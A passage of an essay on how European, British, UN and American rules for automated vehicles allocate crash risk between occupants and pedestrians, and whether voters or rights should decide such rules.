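The European Commission appointed its own expert group, which reported in September 2020. According to Kirchmair, the experts declined to prescribe solutions to all possible dilemmas. They said a car that normally minimises risk might have difficulty switching to a separate program for dilemmas, and they stressed the need to involve the public. Their doubt about switching is a good reason to settle how cars divide risk in ordinary driving, instead of writing a special rule for emergencies.

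The European Commission later set binding rules in *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which governs the approval of fully automated vehicles. Under its 2022 wording, the protection of people outside the car "shall not be subordinated to the protection of human life inside" it. The regulation also forbids weighing people by personal characteristics. A car's strategy for avoiding or softening collisions should take account of how vulnerable other road users are.

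The Comenius blog's *Top priority* interprets this as a principle that all lives have equal value, whether people are inside or outside the car. But the wording only sets a minimum for people outside, so a manufacturer could give them more protection than occupants. Kirchmair adds that the regulation, like the German act, does not settle whether a car may steer towards a smaller group to save a larger one. It requires manufacturers to minimise risks to occupants and other road users, and a court could interpret that as including such a swerve or not.

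The clause about people outside the car is also part of the requirements for critical situations and emergency manoeuvres. A cautious lawyer might extend it to lane position, but a manufacturer could argue that passing a cyclist is normal driving, so the clause doesn't apply.

In normal driving, the regulation's general safety standard may matter more. It treats a risk as unreasonable if the overall risk to occupants and other road users is higher than with a manually driven vehicle in comparable conditions. Suppose human drivers would kill 50 occupants and 50 people outside over some distance, and a fleet of automated cars would kill 10 occupants and 55 people outside. Total deaths would fall from 100 to 65, so the fleet would seem to meet the standard even though it would kill five more people outside. To prevent this, a regulator would have to check the risk to each group separately.

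Testing may have the same gap. In comments on the draft regulation, ETSC objected that the tests dealt mainly with how automated vehicles behave towards other vehicles and did not sufficiently cover pedestrians and cyclists in towns. The European Commission (2026) has since amended the annex on how authorities check the vehicles and added another annex. The regulation remains in force, but it covers only vehicles that work in predefined areas, on fixed routes or in car parks, so it suits robotaxis and shuttles better than a private car that can drive itself anywhere.

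Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires ministers to issue a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated cars at least as safe as "careful and competent human drivers" and making the roads safer than they would be without them. The first aim sets a higher standard than the average driver, who is sometimes tired or drunk. Both aims concern overall safety, and neither by itself determines how much of the remaining risk should fall on pedestrians. That depends on how ministers write the principles and how regulators apply them.

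A UN vehicle forum adopted new rules for automated vehicles on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). The rules are in two texts because countries approve cars under different systems. The United States, China, Japan, Britain and the EU all welcomed the drafts, according to session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026). In July, Gardner expected the rules to make it easier to deploy automated vehicles in Britain (*UN automated driving regulation a step change for global AV use*, 2026).

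The UN rules rely less on fixed tests than on monitoring cars in use and on a safety case, which is a manufacturer's documented argument that its car is safe enough. This approach could help regulators enforce neutrality. They cannot tell from injury counts whether a car favours its occupants, but when they review a safety case, they could ask how the software scores each person's risk. A general duty to avoid unreasonable risk would not settle how the software should score it.

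One of the two texts, the draft of Regulation No. 185, had not yet taken effect in early December 2026. The United Nations (2026) sent it to governments in July and gave them six months to object. Even after that, it will not bind a country that has rejected it or chosen not to apply it. The American regulator NHTSA asked the public to comment on the other text in its *Proposal for a New United Nations Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

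Kirchmair reviewed American law in 2023 and found no federal or state rule on dilemmas such as whether to protect occupants or pedestrians. In Arizona, for example, if a driverless car's system fails, the car must reach a "minimal risk condition", meaning a safe state. The requirement does not specify whom the car should protect if it cannot do so.

### Should the majority decide?

Voters did not choose any of these rules directly. Legislatures passed the German and British acts and Arizona's law, while ministers, officials and experts wrote the rest. Anyone can respond to NHTSA's request for comments, but it concerns a long technical document, and those who respond are unlikely to be typical riders or pedestrians.

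The simplest argument for following public opinion is that the public bears the risk. Experts can estimate how many people will die under each rule, but they have no special authority to say how much a pedestrian's protection is worth. The German commission's fourteen eminent members could not agree on whether a car may save the greater number. Kirchmair, who doubts that morality is found only in academic theories, questions the strict German view of human dignity by citing surveys in which most people want cars to save more lives.

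People can refuse to use cars that follow a rule they dislike. American respondents tended to oppose a law enforcing neutrality, so a government that imposed one could delay adoption.

The best argument against leaving everything to the majority is that majorities sometimes want things they have no right to impose. Moral Machine players, for example, preferred to save executives over homeless people. According to Kirchmair, Jean-François Bonnefon, who helped create the survey, has said that it included such characteristics to show the danger of relying only on ordinary people's intuitions. The German and European bans on weighing personal features seem clearly right here, because a homeless person has the same claim to protection as anyone else, however many people disagree.

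Occupants and pedestrians are a harder case, because almost everybody is sometimes one and sometimes the other. But when the eighty drivers in the voting example choose a weight of 2.4, most of the extra danger falls on the twenty people who seldom ride in a car. The drivers are using their votes to move risk onto a minority, which rights are supposed to prevent.

Rights alone do not settle the matter, however. Lawlor and Kauppinen both appeal to rights but disagree about whether the rider or the child should bear the danger in the tunnel case. German scholars argue that the guarantee of human dignity bans offsetting lives, while Kirchmair argues that the European right to life does not. Judges who chose among these views would also be making a political decision, and voters could not easily reverse it.

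It would be reasonable for rights to exclude some rules and for voters to choose among the rest. The German commission suggested something similar when it discussed whether people should be able to overrule a car's software. It wanted such decisions to come from a process "based on democracy and fundamental rights".

German and European law exclude occupant-favouring rules in emergencies, but not pedestrian-favouring ones. If the only principle were that every life counts equally, the law should exclude both. Legislators who want to keep the difference need another reason, such as Kauppinen's claim that riders create the danger. That reason is weaker for disabled riders who have no alternative to the car. They could fairly ask for the same protection against a majority of pedestrians as pedestrians have against a majority of drivers.

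If a government did hold a vote, the result would depend heavily on the wording. "Should cars protect everyone equally?" and "Should your car be allowed to sacrifice your child?" could both describe the neutral rule, but the surveys that mentioned relatives suggest they would get very different answers. A fairer question would include the expected deaths inside and outside the car under each rule.

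### People without a vote

Children are the largest group missing from such a vote. Suppose a town has 80 adults and 20 children, and a neutral rule would make 42 adults less safe and everyone else safer. The rule would benefit 58 of the 100 residents, but if the adults voted according to their own risk, it would lose by 42 votes to 38.

Parents could correct this by voting on their children's behalf. If three of the 42 did so, the rule would pass by 41 to 39. But parents also think of the child in the back seat, so many of them lean towards saving occupants. They would represent their children better if they knew how much danger the children faced in the car and on the street.

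Tourists and foreign residents are often on foot and usually cannot vote in national elections, so their safety depends on voters' goodwill or on rules that protect everyone. The European clause protects everyone by referring to human life outside the vehicle, whatever a person's age or nationality.

Pedestrians in other jurisdictions have a similar problem, because cars cross borders and manufacturers sell the same model in many countries. If people in a country where nearly everyone drives voted for cars that favoured occupants, those cars could endanger pedestrians in neighbouring countries who had no say. A common rule would take everyone's interests into account, which is an advantage of European and UN regulation. But government representatives negotiate these rules in meetings that few voters have heard of, so it is harder for people to influence the rules or to know whom to blame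 for them.

Under the European regulation, national governments can still regulate how fully automated vehicles circulate and how safely they operate in traffic. A country with many pedestrians could therefore require lower speeds in its towns, even for a car approved by another country.
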